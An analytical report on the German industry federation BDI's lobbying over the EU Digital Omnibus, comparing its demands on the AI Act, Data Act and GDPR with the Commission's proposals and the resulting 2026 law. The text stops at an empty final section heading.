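# The BDI's position on the EU Digital Omnibus and the simplification of the AI Act

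## Who is the BDI, and what did the Digital Omnibus propose?

The Digital Omnibus is a package of two bills that the European Commission published on 19 November 2025 to simplify EU law on artificial intelligence and data. One bill amends the AI Act, a 2024 EU law that sets duties for AI systems according to their risk. The other changes several data, privacy and cybersecurity laws. Business associations, including the Federation of German Industries (Bundesverband der Deutschen Industrie, BDI), had pressed for relief during 2025. The BDI's demands went well beyond what the Commission then proposed.

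The BDI is the umbrella body for German industry's sector associations. In its entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), it claims to speak for 38 associations with more than 100,000 companies and about eight million employees. The same entry, however, counts only 32 members on 1 January 2026. The BDI reported lobbying costs of just over €9.55 million for 2025 and the equivalent of 38.75 full-time lobbying posts, and it named 132 people who lobby on its behalf. Its costs for 2024 were about €7.8 million, according to the Lobbyregister's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025). Only part of this money went into digital policy, since the BDI lists 162 legislative projects, including railway funding. Its president since early 2025 is Peter Leibinger, who chairs the supervisory board of the machine maker Trumpf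 and whom BDI members have re-elected for a second term. Much of the BDI's work consists of sending papers to lawmakers and ministries. On 15 July 2025 it sent a 28-page paper on EU digital rules to members of the Bundestag and to the ministries for the interior, digital affairs and the economy, according to the Lobbyregister's *Digitalregulierung der EU innovationsfreundlicher ausgestalten (Digital Simplification Package)* (2026). The BDI also has an office in Brussels and an entry in the EU's Transparency Register. Its position paper *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), named after the Commission's bill, makes separate requests to the Commission and to the European Parliament.

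### The law before the change

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. It bans a few practices. It sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and lighter ones for limited-risk systems such as chatbots, whose providers mainly have to make clear that people are dealing with a machine. The provider of a high-risk system, meaning the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, must check the quality of the training data, document how the system works, make human oversight possible, show that the system is robust and run a quality management system. The deployer, a company that uses the system professionally, also has some duties.

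An AI system becomes high-risk either through its use or through the product it belongs to. Annex III of the Act lists the uses, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. Annex I lists EU product laws, and most of industry is affected through these. For example, a metal press might have a camera and a trained image model that stops the press when a hand gets too close to the tool. The model is a safety component of the press, so it counts as high-risk if machinery law requires an outside body to check the press before sale.

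Annex I has two sections, and much of the BDI's case depends on the difference between them. In November 2025, Section A had twelve entries, including machinery and medical devices. The high-risk duties apply directly to these products, so a machinery maker must satisfy both the machinery rules and the AI Act. Section B covers products such as cars and aircraft. Hardly any of the AI Act applies to them directly, but the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it later writes detailed rules under the aviation or vehicle laws. An aircraft maker can therefore keep following aviation law until that law changes.

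These requirements are too general for an engineer to build to. The Act requires robustness, for instance, but gives no error rate for a camera that watches for hands. European standards bodies are supposed to supply the detail in harmonised standards, and a product that follows one is presumed to meet the law. The press goes through the ordinary machinery procedure, in which a notified body (a testing organisation that a member state has approved for the job) examines the AI requirements along with the rest. Some product laws let a maker skip the notified body if it has applied harmonised standards that cover all their requirements. The AI Act keeps that option only if harmonised standards, or "common specifications" that the Commission issues in their place, also cover every AI requirement. Late AI standards therefore leave a machine builder's engineers without an agreed target, and the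 company may have to wait for an outside check it could otherwise have skipped.

The bans and the rules for general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and many other products, already applied when the Commission made its proposal. The high-risk duties were due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2027 for Annex I products, including the press.

The press also falls under the Data Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/2854, which has applied since 12 September 2025 and gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate. A factory that owns the press can ask for its records of cycles, forces and faults, and can have the manufacturer send them to an independent repair firm. The manufacturer may worry that the records reveal how its control software works. *EU Digital Omnibus and Data Act*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells,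 describes three steps for such trade secrets: the manufacturer shares them under agreed safeguards, withholds them if the other side rejects or breaches the safeguards, and refuses altogether only in exceptional cases where serious economic damage is highly likely. The Data Act also makes it easier to switch between cloud services.

If the camera films recognisable workers, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies too. Since 25 May 2018 it has governed how information about identifiable people is handled. A company needs a legal basis for each use, such as consent, a contract or a "legitimate interest" that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh. The company must also tell people what it does with their data and report serious leaks. Stricter rules apply to special categories of data, such as health or ethnic origin.

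### The AI omnibus

In its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), bill COM(2025) 836, the European Commission gave practical reasons for changing the AI Act so soon: the standards were late, member states were slow to appoint authorities and notified bodies, and companies lacked guidance. It argued that starting the high-risk duties on schedule would raise costs and slow innovation. The Commission had received 718 responses to three consultations in spring 2025 and 513 to a call for evidence that autumn, and it reported broad support for simpler application of some rules. It did no formal impact assessment, arguing that the amendments were technical and left no real policy options to compare.

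The delay is the core of the bill. Once the Commission formally decided that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, the duties would start six months later for Annex III uses and 12 months later for Annex I products. If the decision came late or never came, the duties would start on fixed dates anyway.

| | Original start | Start after a Commission decision | Latest start | Longest possible delay |
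|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 6 months later | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 12 months later | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The earlier of the two dates would have applied. With a decision on 1 March 2027, recruitment software would have had to comply from 1 September 2027 and the press from 1 March 2028. A decision on 1 October 2027 would have changed neither deadline, because both end dates fell before the waiting periods would have ended.

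The trigger is looser than waiting for standards, which is how people often describe it. The European Commission wrote in recital 22 (recitals are the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) that the support "may include" harmonised standards, common specifications and its own guidelines. Under that wording, the Commission could have started the clock based on guidelines while the standards for the press were still in draft.

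For a machine builder, the rules for existing models may matter nearly as much as the dates. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. In recital 21 the Commission explained that this exemption covers a whole type and model. If a maker has lawfully sold a single press of a given model before the start date, it can go on selling identical ones without new certification. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whatever their age.

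Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as artificial. The Commission proposed keeping the start date of 2 August 2026 but giving providers whose systems were on the market before then until 2 February 2027 to add the marking.

The AI Act already had easier rules for small and medium-sized enterprises, and the Commission proposed extending some of them to small mid-caps, companies that have just outgrown that category. Small mid-caps could file technical documentation on a simplified form, which notified bodies would have to accept. Where the Act limits fines using both a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover, the lower figure would apply to them. Companies of all sizes would no longer have to make sure that their staff understand AI. Instead, the Commission and the member states would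 have to encourage AI training. Deployers of high-risk systems would keep their separate training obligations.

The registration change concerns systems listed in Annex III that do only narrow or preparatory work. A provider may conclude that such a system is not high-risk but, under the original rules, still had to register it in an EU database. The Commission proposed to drop the registration requirement and keep the duty to document the assessment. National authorities could ask to see that document, but they would first have to know about the system, which the database would no longer list.

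The Commission wanted to let more companies use sensitive personal data to find and correct bias in AI. Testing whether a recruitment tool treats ethnic groups differently, for example, is hard without knowing who belongs to which group, and the GDPR restricts the use of such data. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use it for this purpose in exceptional cases. A new Article 4a would extend this to deployers and to the providers of all other AI systems and models, where necessary and proportionate. A company could use the data only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, was inadequate for the purpose. It would have to restrict access to the data, not pass it on, delete it after correcting the bias, and record why it was needed.

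The bill would also make the AI Office, a unit of the Commission, the only supervisor of AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. The Office could impose fines, and the Commission would itself check high-risk systems in this group before sale wherever the Act requires an outside assessment. The Commission estimated that these tasks would require 53 full-time posts, 15 of which it could fill from existing staff. The arrangement excludes products under Annex I, so the maker of the press would still deal with national authorities.

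The maker would, however, be able to try out its camera in a working factory before selling it, because the Commission wanted to allow Section A products to be tested in real-world conditions outside a regulatory "sandbox", a test environment under official supervision. Until then, only Annex III systems could be tested this way. For Section B products, such as cars, member states and the Commission could arrange trials through voluntary written agreements. Testing organisations that want approval under both the AI Act and a Section A product law could file one application and go through one assessment, if the product law provides for that.

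### The data omnibus

The changes to laws other than the AI Act went into a second bill, COM(2025) 837, which allowed the AI changes to move ahead alone. Negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI bill on 7 May 2026 and Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), while the data bill took longer.

According to the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), the text of that second bill, EU data law had become a set of overlapping acts with definitions that did not quite match. The Commission proposed to repeal three of them (the Data Governance Act, the Open Data Directive and the regulation on the free flow of non-personal data) and to move the provisions it wanted to keep into the Data Act. Under the proposal, authorities could demand data from companies only in public emergencies, whereas the existing law also covers other exceptional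 needs. Providers of custom-made cloud services and smaller cloud companies would be exempt from some of the rules on switching providers.

The manufacturer of the press would gain a new ground for withholding trade secrets. It can already refuse to share them as a last resort, but it has to argue that serious economic damage is likely. Under the proposal, it could also refuse to share them with a user, or with a third party the user has chosen, if there is a high risk that they end up unlawfully in a country with weaker protection than the EU's, or with a company under such a country's control.

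The most basic of the GDPR changes is to the definition of personal data. Clifford Chance's *All aboard the Digital Omnibus?* (2025), a law firm briefing, calls the Commission's approach "subjective" and "entity-driven", meaning that whether data are personal depends on who holds them. Suppose the press logs an operator number with every cycle. The factory can identify operator 14 from its staff list. If the manufacturer receives the log without the list and has no realistic means of identifying the operator, the data would be personal for the factory but not for the manufacturer, which could then use them outside the GDPR. The Commission presented the change as writing into law what the EU's Court of Justice had already ruled on pseudonymised data.

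A new Article 88c would state that companies can rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop and run AI. *The Digital Omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, lists this as a clearer legal basis for training models. The manufacturer of the press could cite Article 88c when it trains the next version of its model on footage of workers' hands, but it would still have to weigh its interest against the workers' interests.

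Cookie banners come from a separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, which requires consent before a website stores or reads information on someone's device. The Commission wanted to bring this requirement under the GDPR wherever personal data are involved. Consent would still be required, except for certain low-risk purposes. Six months after technical standards exist, websites would also have to respect a choice the user has set once in the browser. Media companies would be exempt from respecting these browser settings, because the Commission did not want to endanger the advertising income of independent journalism.

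The last large item is incident reporting. After a cyberattack, a company may have to report the same event under several laws. White & Case's *EU Digital Omnibus* lists five laws whose reports the bill would send through a single entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reporting duties would mostly stay the same, except that under the GDPR companies would have 96 hours instead of 72 to report a data breach, and would have to report fewer breaches.

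The Commission estimated that the AI omnibus would save between €297.2 million and €433.2 million. For the data omnibus, it estimated savings of at least €1 billion a year plus a one-off €1 billion, and a total of at least €5 billion over three years by 2029. Three years at €1 billion plus the one-off €1 billion come to only €4 billion, so reaching €5 billion would require a fourth year or yearly savings well above the stated minimum. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025), a news article from the same day, gives €5 billion as a maximum ("up to") for the measures as a whole. The figure is probably best read as a rough order of magnitude.

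## What did the BDI want changed in the AI Act, and what did it get?

The BDI's two largest demands on the AI Act were a two-year delay of the high-risk duties and a separate path for industrial products. The July 2026 law delayed the duties by less than two years and created a separate path only for machinery. Most of the BDI's smaller requests failed, and on a few points the law was worse for the BDI than the Commission's proposal.

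### The demands of July 2025

In its paper of 15 July 2025, *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, the BDI (2025) asked for 24 more months for both Annex III uses and Annex I products. Like the Commission later, it cited late standards and slow national authorities. It also warned that many companies would put off investing in high-risk AI if the deadlines held, and that even the definition of "high-risk" still needed interpretation.

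The BDI was inconsistent about the length of the delay, though. Elsewhere in the paper, it asked the Commission to postpone or ease digital laws in general until 36 months after standards are available, which would have meant a longer delay with no fixed end. It also wanted 24 more months for the rules on general-purpose models, which were due to start 18 days later.

On industrial products, the BDI made two requests that are not quite consistent. The first was to take everything under Annex I out of the AI Act and leave any AI rules to the sector laws, "if there is a need for regulation". The second, milder request was to merge the two sections of Annex I and treat all products under Section B logic, so that AI requirements would apply to them later and through their own product laws. Under the first request, the metal press with the hand-detecting camera might never have faced AI-specific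 requirements. Under the second, it would face them once the Commission had written them into machinery law, and the BDI wanted no sector law to impose stricter requirements than the AI Act does.

Some of the BDI's reasons were practical. Notified bodies were already under strain, and the BDI doubted that they had the authority or the equipment to check AI. It also argued that Annex I products face some of the Act's heaviest duties even though they pose some of the lowest risks to fundamental rights. This is plausible for fundamental rights, since these products include machines such as industrial presses, which don't decide who gets a job. But the Act also protects health and safety, and a press can crush a worker's hand if its camera fails.

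Bitkom, the German digital industry association, had argued much of this case a month earlier in nearly the same words. Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* and the BDI's paper both say that Annex I "should be streamlined by merging its two sections", and the footnotes to the passage also match. The BDI may have borrowed the text, or both may have worked from a shared draft. The BDI added the point about fundamental rights and left out one of Bitkom's requests. Both associations complained that car makers, who are already in Section B, risk double regulation, but only Bitkom asked to remove the car laws from Annex I. This leaves a gap in the BDI's argument, because it recommended Section B as the model for all of industry just after describing the trouble it causes for cars. Only the BDI's more radical request, excluding Annex I altogether, would have solved that problem.

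The remaining demands of the BDI's July paper were narrower:

- **Corporate groups.** A company that builds an AI tool for its own subsidiary has the same duties as one that sells it to strangers. The BDI wanted to exempt such cases, arguing that the Act mostly guards against risks to consumers and the public. It made an exception for rules that protect employees, such as those on recruitment and performance evaluation.
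- **Documentation.** The BDI considered the required file on each high-risk system too extensive, with its design specifications, hardware requirements and possibly pictures of components. It asked for less of it, and for templates based on examples.
- **General-purpose models.** The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The BDI called such thresholds arbitrary and wanted them to reflect actual risk, but did not suggest how to measure it. Bitkom did: it proposed regular reviews of the threshold and, in the long run, tests for dangerous capabilities such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. The BDI also wanted to spare companies that merely fine-tune somebody else's model.

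### The answer to the Commission's bill

In its response to the AI omnibus on 23 February 2026, the BDI (2026) welcomed the relief for small mid-caps, the wider permission to use sensitive data against bias, the EU-level sandbox and the end of registration for systems that a provider judges not to be high-risk. It disliked a new list of codes for the kinds of AI each notified body may check, which it thought premature before the standards exist. Its main complaint was that the delay was too short, too uncertain and likely to come too late.

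The BDI wanted one fixed date instead of the two-part mechanism, which created the uncertainty. It wrongly described the mechanism as a power of the Commission to "trigger delays", when a Commission decision could only have shortened the delay. The objection still holds, because a company planning a product in early 2026 could not have known whether it had until December 2027 or several months less.

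The BDI asked the Commission to split the delay from the rest of the bill and Parliament to fast-track it, so that it would take effect before August 2026. It repeated this on 10 March in its *Digital Fitness Check* (2026). Two days later it was one of 48 signatories of DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), which made the same two main requests, a standalone delay and a move of regulated products from Section A to Section B. As a precedent, the signatories cited the postponement of parts of the EU's sustainability rules, which the Commission proposed in February 2025 and Parliament approved on 3 April, bypassing the committee stage. They also cited two estimates of the initial cost of one high-risk system for a smaller company: up to €319,000 according to the Commission, or €600,000 with certification and staff according to a study for the German AI Association.

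The BDI argued for a full 24 months on the grounds that companies would depend on up to 35 harmonised standards, and that even one typically takes at least 12 months to put into practice. Bitkom had used both figures in 2025. Since companies would work on many standards at once, the relevant measure is how much time remains after the last one appears. Bitkom thought the full set might not be ready before December 2026. On that estimate, the BDI's dates would have left 20 months for Annex III uses and 32 for Annex I products, while the Commission's latest dates left 12 and 20. The BDI's figures therefore support its objection to a start six months after the standards. They give much weaker support for 24 months over the Commission's latest dates, unless the standards are delayed again or the number of them slows companies down.

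The BDI had a clearer case on transparency. Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated content and deployers to disclose certain kinds of it. The Commission's code of practice was due in May or June 2026, only weeks before both duties began. The Commission's six-month grace period covered only the marking duty and only existing systems. A system launched on 3 August 2026 would have had no grace period, and deployers would have had to disclose content that might not yet be marked. The BDI asked for 12 months for both duties, with new systems included.

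### The call to delete Article 27

In its February paper, the BDI made one new demand, to delete Article 27, which requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before certain high-risk systems go into use. It argued that the data protection impact assessment under the GDPR covers practically the same concerns, so a second assessment adds work but little protection.

The BDI wrongly wrote that Article 27 binds providers. The duty falls on certain deployers: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A bank that scores loan applicants has to do the assessment, but the maker of an industrial press and an ordinary factory that buys it do not. Deleting Article 27 would therefore have done little for most manufacturers. Bitkom used the same sentence in 2025,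 so the error seems to have been copied with the wording, although a footnote in Bitkom's paper names the right groups.

The two assessments do overlap, but the original Article 27(4) already addressed this. If a data protection assessment met some of the obligations, the rights assessment only had to complement it. Bitkom acknowledged this provision and asked to extend it so that one assessment could replace the other. The BDI did not mention the provision and asked for the duty to carry out a rights assessment to be deleted. The European Commission had left that duty in place and promised guidelines with a template.

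In July 2025 the BDI had written that simplification "cannot be reached by reducing the rights of natural persons". Deleting Article 27 would have removed a check meant to catch violations before they happen, though the rights themselves would have remained protected by the GDPR and anti-discrimination law. The GDPR assessment starts from the processing of personal data, whereas the Article 27 assessment starts from the use of the system, including which groups it may harm, how people will supervise it, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong. The BDI's two positions are consistent only if the GDPR assessment reliably catches what the Article 27 assessment would, which the BDI asserted without giving an example. Lawmakers instead chose to let the two assessments share paperwork, which addresses the BDI's complaint about duplication.

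### From the May agreement to the law

The negotiations nearly proved the BDI right about timing. An agreement due in late April 2026 was delayed by the dispute over Annex I, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. During the talks, Holger Lösch, the BDI's deputy director general, returned to the harder line for one sector, calling in a press release for applications under machinery law to be excluded from the AI Act's scope.

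After the deal of 7 May, the European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text in place of its own March amendments, and the Council followed on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the text was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. That was six days before the Annex III duties would have started, so the delay took effect in time through the ordinary procedure, without a separate bill.

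Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 sets fixed dates, as the BDI had asked, but they are earlier than the BDI wanted. The BDI's 24-month delay would have moved the start to August 2028 for Annex III uses and August 2029 for Annex I products. The regulation sets 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. These are the latest start dates the Commission had proposed. In the negotiations, industry gained the removal of a possible earlier start, so a company can now plan with one date.

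Lawmakers decided against the BDI on several smaller points. They cut the grace period for marking AI content from six months to four, ending on 2 December 2026, and gave none to deployers or new systems. They kept the registration whose proposed removal the BDI had welcomed, but shortened the form. They allowed the use of sensitive data against bias only where "strictly necessary", although the BDI had wanted a more flexible rule. Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, a duty the Commission had wanted to lift, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The law also includes the new codes for notified bodies and new bans on AI systems that produce child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans are unrelated to the BDI's demands.

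Industry got a narrower definition of "safety component", the term that determines whether AI in a product counts as high-risk. AI that only serves convenience, efficiency or quality control no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger people. For example, a model that tunes a press to save energy would normally fall outside the definition, but a camera that watches for hands in the press is still covered.

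### What changed for machinery

The Machinery Regulation moved from Section A to Section B of Annex I, but AI systems under it can still be classified as high-risk. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 expressly keeps Article 6(1), the classification rule, in force for Section B products and refers to machinery AI "classified as high-risk" under that rule. The legal text therefore does not support the BDI's statement in *AI Act Omnibus*, its article on the May agreement, that these systems "will no longer be automatically classified as high-risk". Classification was also never automatic for all AI in machines, since it depended on the safety function and on whether the product needed an outside check.

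Hardly any of the AI Act now applies directly to the press. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as data quality, documentation, human oversight and robustness. It must also carry over the provider's duties on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. These requirements and duties must apply by 2 August 2028, when the AI Act's own duties begin for the products left in Section A. The legal guide *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped, which is about right.

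The maker of the press still benefits, because it can follow one law and one procedure. But its engineers may work to the same technical documents as before, since they can use the AI Act's standards until AI standards for machinery exist. The BDI also did not get the ceiling it wanted, because the law requires protection "consistent with" the AI Act but does not forbid the Commission to go further. The factory that buys the press may gain more, because the AI Act's duties for deployers, such as informing workers' representatives about a high-risk system, no longer apply directly to machinery, and the Commission does not have to carry them over.

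DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a press release on the agreement, claims that the move saves a typical smaller manufacturer up to €600,000 in the first year. That looks too high, because the March letter estimated the entire initial cost of compliance at the same amount, and machinery law will reintroduce much of the compliance work.

The other eleven entries in Section A, including medical devices, stay there and get a weaker form of relief. Where a product law already protects people at least as well as an AI Act requirement, the Commission can limit that requirement. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027.

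### Demands and results

| BDI demand | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III duties 24 months later (August 2028) | Up to 16 months later, possibly less | 16 months later (2 December 2027) |
| Annex I duties 24 months later (August 2029) | Up to 12 months later, possibly less | 12 months later (2 August 2028) |
| One fixed date for each group | No, a Commission decision could bring the start forward | Yes |
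| Separate, fast-tracked bill for the delay | No | No |
| All Annex I products under Section B, or out of the Act | No | Machinery moved to Section B; limited relief possible for Section A |
| 12 months' grace on marking and disclosure, also for new systems | Six months, marking only, existing systems only | Four months, marking only, existing systems only |
| Delete Article 27 | Kept, with a template to follow | Kept, with easier reuse of the data protection assessment |
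| Exemption within corporate groups | No | No |
| Less documentation for all high-risk systems | Simplified form for smaller companies and small mid-caps | Same as the proposal |
| New thresholds for general-purpose models | No | No |

The BDI spoke of "concrete relief for industry". It praised the new dates as realistic and said they gave planning certainty, without mentioning that it had asked for more, and it saw industry's input reflected in the changes to the high-risk definition and the conformity assessment. It also said that many sectors still risk overlapping requirements and that the real relief will depend on how the new provisions work in practice. Bitkom was less enthusiastic. In its *EU Trilogverhandlungen AI Act* (2026), Susanne Dehmel of its management board called the deal a good signal but said it fell short of what was possible and necessary. This was closer to the general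 view, since Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reported that business associations all welcomed the delay but had wanted more for industrial AI. Much of what they wanted now depends on the Commission, which has until August 2027 to define the relief for Section A and until August 2028 to have the machinery rules in force.

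## What did the BDI want from the data laws, and why did it oppose the Council's compromise?

The BDI wanted the Data Act to require less data sharing from companies and the GDPR to impose fewer duties on them where the risk to people is low. In June 2026 it opposed a compromise in the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, mainly because the text dropped several of the Commission's proposed GDPR changes. It also wanted trade secrets excluded entirely from the Data Act. The Council postponed its decision within days but agreed on a position in October, and the data omnibus was still not law in December 2026.

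### What the BDI asked for in July 2025

In its paper of 15 July 2025, two months before the Data Act began to apply, the BDI asked for the Act to be delayed by at least two years or, failing that, reassessed within 18 months of its start. It cited a Bitkom survey in which only 5 percent of companies had implemented the law, and it complained that many member states had not named an authority to enforce it. Germany's own implementing law, which puts the Federal Network Agency in charge, took effect only on 30 May 2026, according to the law firm newsletter *Regulating Data* (Simmons & Simmons, 2026).

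Some BDI members wanted "even a removal of the Data Act", but the BDI asked for far-reaching changes instead. It wanted companies to be able to refuse in advance to hand over trade secrets. It also wanted the company that holds a product's data, usually the manufacturer, to have its own right to use that data for quality control, safety, research and diagnostics. The BDI asked that authorities be able to demand company data only in public emergencies, and that medium-sized companies and small mid-caps get the same exceptions from the rules on product data as small firms. Of these requests, the Commission fully took up only the limit on authorities, which the Council then kept in its June text.

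The BDI complained that the GDPR imposes the same duties whatever the risk. Like the metal press, the machine in its example stores the staff number of the person who operates it, and nobody processes the number any further. The BDI called the risk "little, if not non-existent" and saw no need for extensive information duties or records. That assessment depends largely on nobody using the number, though. If the press stores it with every cycle, a supervisor can see how fast operator 14 works.

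### The dispute over trade secrets

Suppose the factory asks the manufacturer of the press to send the machine's records to an independent repair firm that competes with the manufacturer's own service department. The firm needs the records to find out why a part keeps wearing out, but the manufacturer fears that the force curves will reveal how its control software works.

Under the Data Act, the manufacturer can refuse only as a last resort. It must justify the refusal for these particular data and notify the national authority, as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026), a note to the member states' ambassadors, explains. The Commission wanted to add a ground for refusal that concerns foreign countries. The BDI wanted a much wider one, and set out its wording in *Omnibus for the digital acquis* (2026), its paper of 23 February on the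 data omnibus. The manufacturer could refuse in the following cases:

| | Repair firm with no foreign control | Repair firm controlled from a country with weaker protection |
|---|---|---|
| Data Act today | Serious economic damage is highly likely despite all safeguards | Same test, with poor enforcement abroad as possible evidence |
| Commission, November 2025 | Same as today | Also if there is a high risk that someone unlawfully acquires, uses or discloses the secret |
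| BDI's first choice | Whenever the data are a trade secret or would reveal one | Same |
| BDI's fallback | The manufacturer can reasonably expect a loss of confidentiality, control or commercial value, or any risk that others infer the secret | Also if it has reasonable concerns about legal protection in that country |

The BDI called the Commission's version "unacceptable". It argued that the foreign-country ground was not new, because poor enforcement abroad already counts. This understates the change, since the manufacturer would no longer have to show likely economic damage in such cases. But the BDI is right that the proposal would not help a manufacturer whose competitor is a European repair firm.

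The BDI mainly argues that a disclosed secret is lost for good, while the law requires proof of damage that has not happened yet. This is a real difficulty, because a machine builder can hardly prove what a competitor will do with a force curve. The BDI's fallback wording would solve the problem by leaving almost everything to the manufacturer's judgement. The manufacturer's assessment "shall be deemed sufficient" if it rests on elements such as the sensitivity of the data or the foreseeable risk of misuse "in aftermarket or competitive contexts". Independent repair is part of the aftermarket, and detailed machine data probably always carry some risk of inference. The manufacturer could therefore refuse most requests like the one in the example, and the factory would struggle to challenge the refusal. The BDI justified its demand largely by competition with non-European companies, but the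 general clause would also apply to European repair firms.

The BDI also drafted a broader right for the manufacturer to use the data itself. At present the manufacturer needs a contract with the factory before it can use the press's non-personal data. The BDI found it paradoxical that the GDPR offers several legal bases for using personal data while the Data Act offers only one for less sensitive machine data. Its draft would add others, including a "legitimate interest" in developing new products. It would still forbid the manufacturer from using the data to learn things about the factory's finances or production methods that could weaken the factory's market position.

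These two requests are harder to defend together than separately. If both were adopted, the manufacturer could use the press data without the factory's agreement, but the factory often couldn't share the same data with a repair firm.

### The verdict on the rest of the package

The BDI said the Digital Omnibus was less ambitious than it had hoped, but more ambitious than it had feared. It supported the new definition of personal data, under which whether data counts as personal depends on who holds it. It wanted the law to state that the same test applies when companies in one corporate group share data. It had doubts about the cookie rules and asked lawmakers to seriously reconsider the provisions on browser settings.

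The BDI also welcomed the single entry point for incident reports, which it expected to cut paperwork significantly and give authorities a daily picture of cyberattacks. But it wanted lawmakers to harmonise the reporting duties too, and to include reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for products with digital elements. It regretted that the Commission had left reform of that law out of the package. It asked for the law to be postponed because more than 40 standards were still in development, and for products it considered harmless to be exempted.

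The Commission's exemptions from the cloud switching rules applied mainly to older contracts. The BDI wanted to exempt software and platform services under new contracts too, regardless of the provider's size. Only basic computing infrastructure would have remained fully subject to the rules.

On 18 March 2026 the BDI published proposals on the GDPR with the French, Italian, Spanish and Swedish business federations. Agence Europe's news report *Personal data* says the five welcomed the Commission's amendments. They argued that the GDPR could empower companies if it were clear and proportionate and regulators took a cooperative approach. Three months later, all but the Spanish federation signed the protest against the Council's text.

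### The businesses that defend the Data Act

Many businesses want access to the data that the BDI wants to protect. On 12 September 2025, the day the Data Act began to apply, 18 European associations urged the Commission to resist "increasing pressure to undermine its core provisions". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance coordinated the appeal, and one of the signatories, FIA Region I, the European branch of the motoring federation FIA, published it as a *Joint Statement* (2025). The associations argued that the Act lets smaller firms move data to a provider of their choice, protects them from unfair contract terms and frees them from dependence on a single cloud company. They warned that "vague references to trade secrets" could shut service providers out.

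Several signatories represent garages, body shops and parts dealers, which are in the same position as the repair firm in the example. Associations of car suppliers and tyre makers signed too, probably because their members need data that vehicle makers hold, so the dispute isn't simply between small and large companies. The *Joint Statement* blamed "Big Tech industry groups" for the pressure on the Act, although two months earlier the BDI had asked for a two-year delay. The BDI complained of high costs without a discernible benefit, and the 18 associations promised more competition and innovation, but neither side put a figure on its claim.

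### Why the BDI rejected the compromise

Cyprus chaired the Council in the first half of 2026 and presented five compromise texts on the data omnibus. The EU's heads of state and government had asked for agreement on all pending simplification packages by the end of the year. On 3 June the BDI and 13 other federations sent the Council a letter, *Digital Omnibus – Preserve Ambition and Deliver Real Simplification* (2026), asking it not to rush. They argued that Parliament would not have a position before early 2027 anyway. The BDI had pressed for speed on the AI bill, but the two requests are compatible. The AI bill had to take effect before August 2026 to be of use, whereas a late data omnibus would leave the existing law in place for longer.

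On 24 June the BDI and ten other federations went further with a *Joint Business Statement* titled "Stop the Council Compromise on Digital Omnibus!". They called the draft of 18 June "unacceptable" and listed seven objections, six of them about the GDPR and the ePrivacy rules:

- **Personal data.** The Council had removed the new definition, which the federations counted among the most meaningful simplifications in the package. They wanted pseudonymised data to count as non-personal for anyone without reasonable means of identifying the people concerned.
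- **AI.** They regretted the deletion of provisions on using personal data for AI, including sensitive data, for which companies can rarely get consent on a large scale.
- **Research.** They said the Council's definition of scientific research would in effect stop companies from using the GDPR's research exception.
- **Automated decisions.** They wanted to keep the Commission's proposal to state clearly when companies may let software make decisions about people.
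- **Interpretation of the GDPR.** They wanted the Commission to settle more questions through binding rules, because they thought the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of the data protection authorities, puts too much weight on individuals' rights.
- **Device data.** They welcomed the removal of the browser settings but wanted a full review of the consent rule, which they said also obstructs fraud detection.

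The seventh objection concerned trade secrets. The federations admitted that the Council's draft "improves the Commission proposal", but they rejected it because a company would still have to prove economic harm case by case. They asked for trade secrets to be fully excluded from the Data Act.

The Council of the EU's revised text of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), shows that the protest was somewhat overstated. The federations appear to list an Article 29a on pseudonymisation as deleted, but the text keeps that article and adds a paragraph to it. The text also amends 14 articles of the GDPR, which Cyprus presented as concrete relief for business. The federations warned of more bureaucracy and higher costs than before, but most of their objections concern relief that companies would not get, which would leave those companies about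 where they are now. The definition of research is the clearest case in which a company might end up worse off.

The federations said nothing about incident reporting, although the Council had replaced the single EU entry point for incident reports with a separate one in each member state. The single entry point was one of the proposals the BDI had praised most in February.

### From the postponement to December 2026

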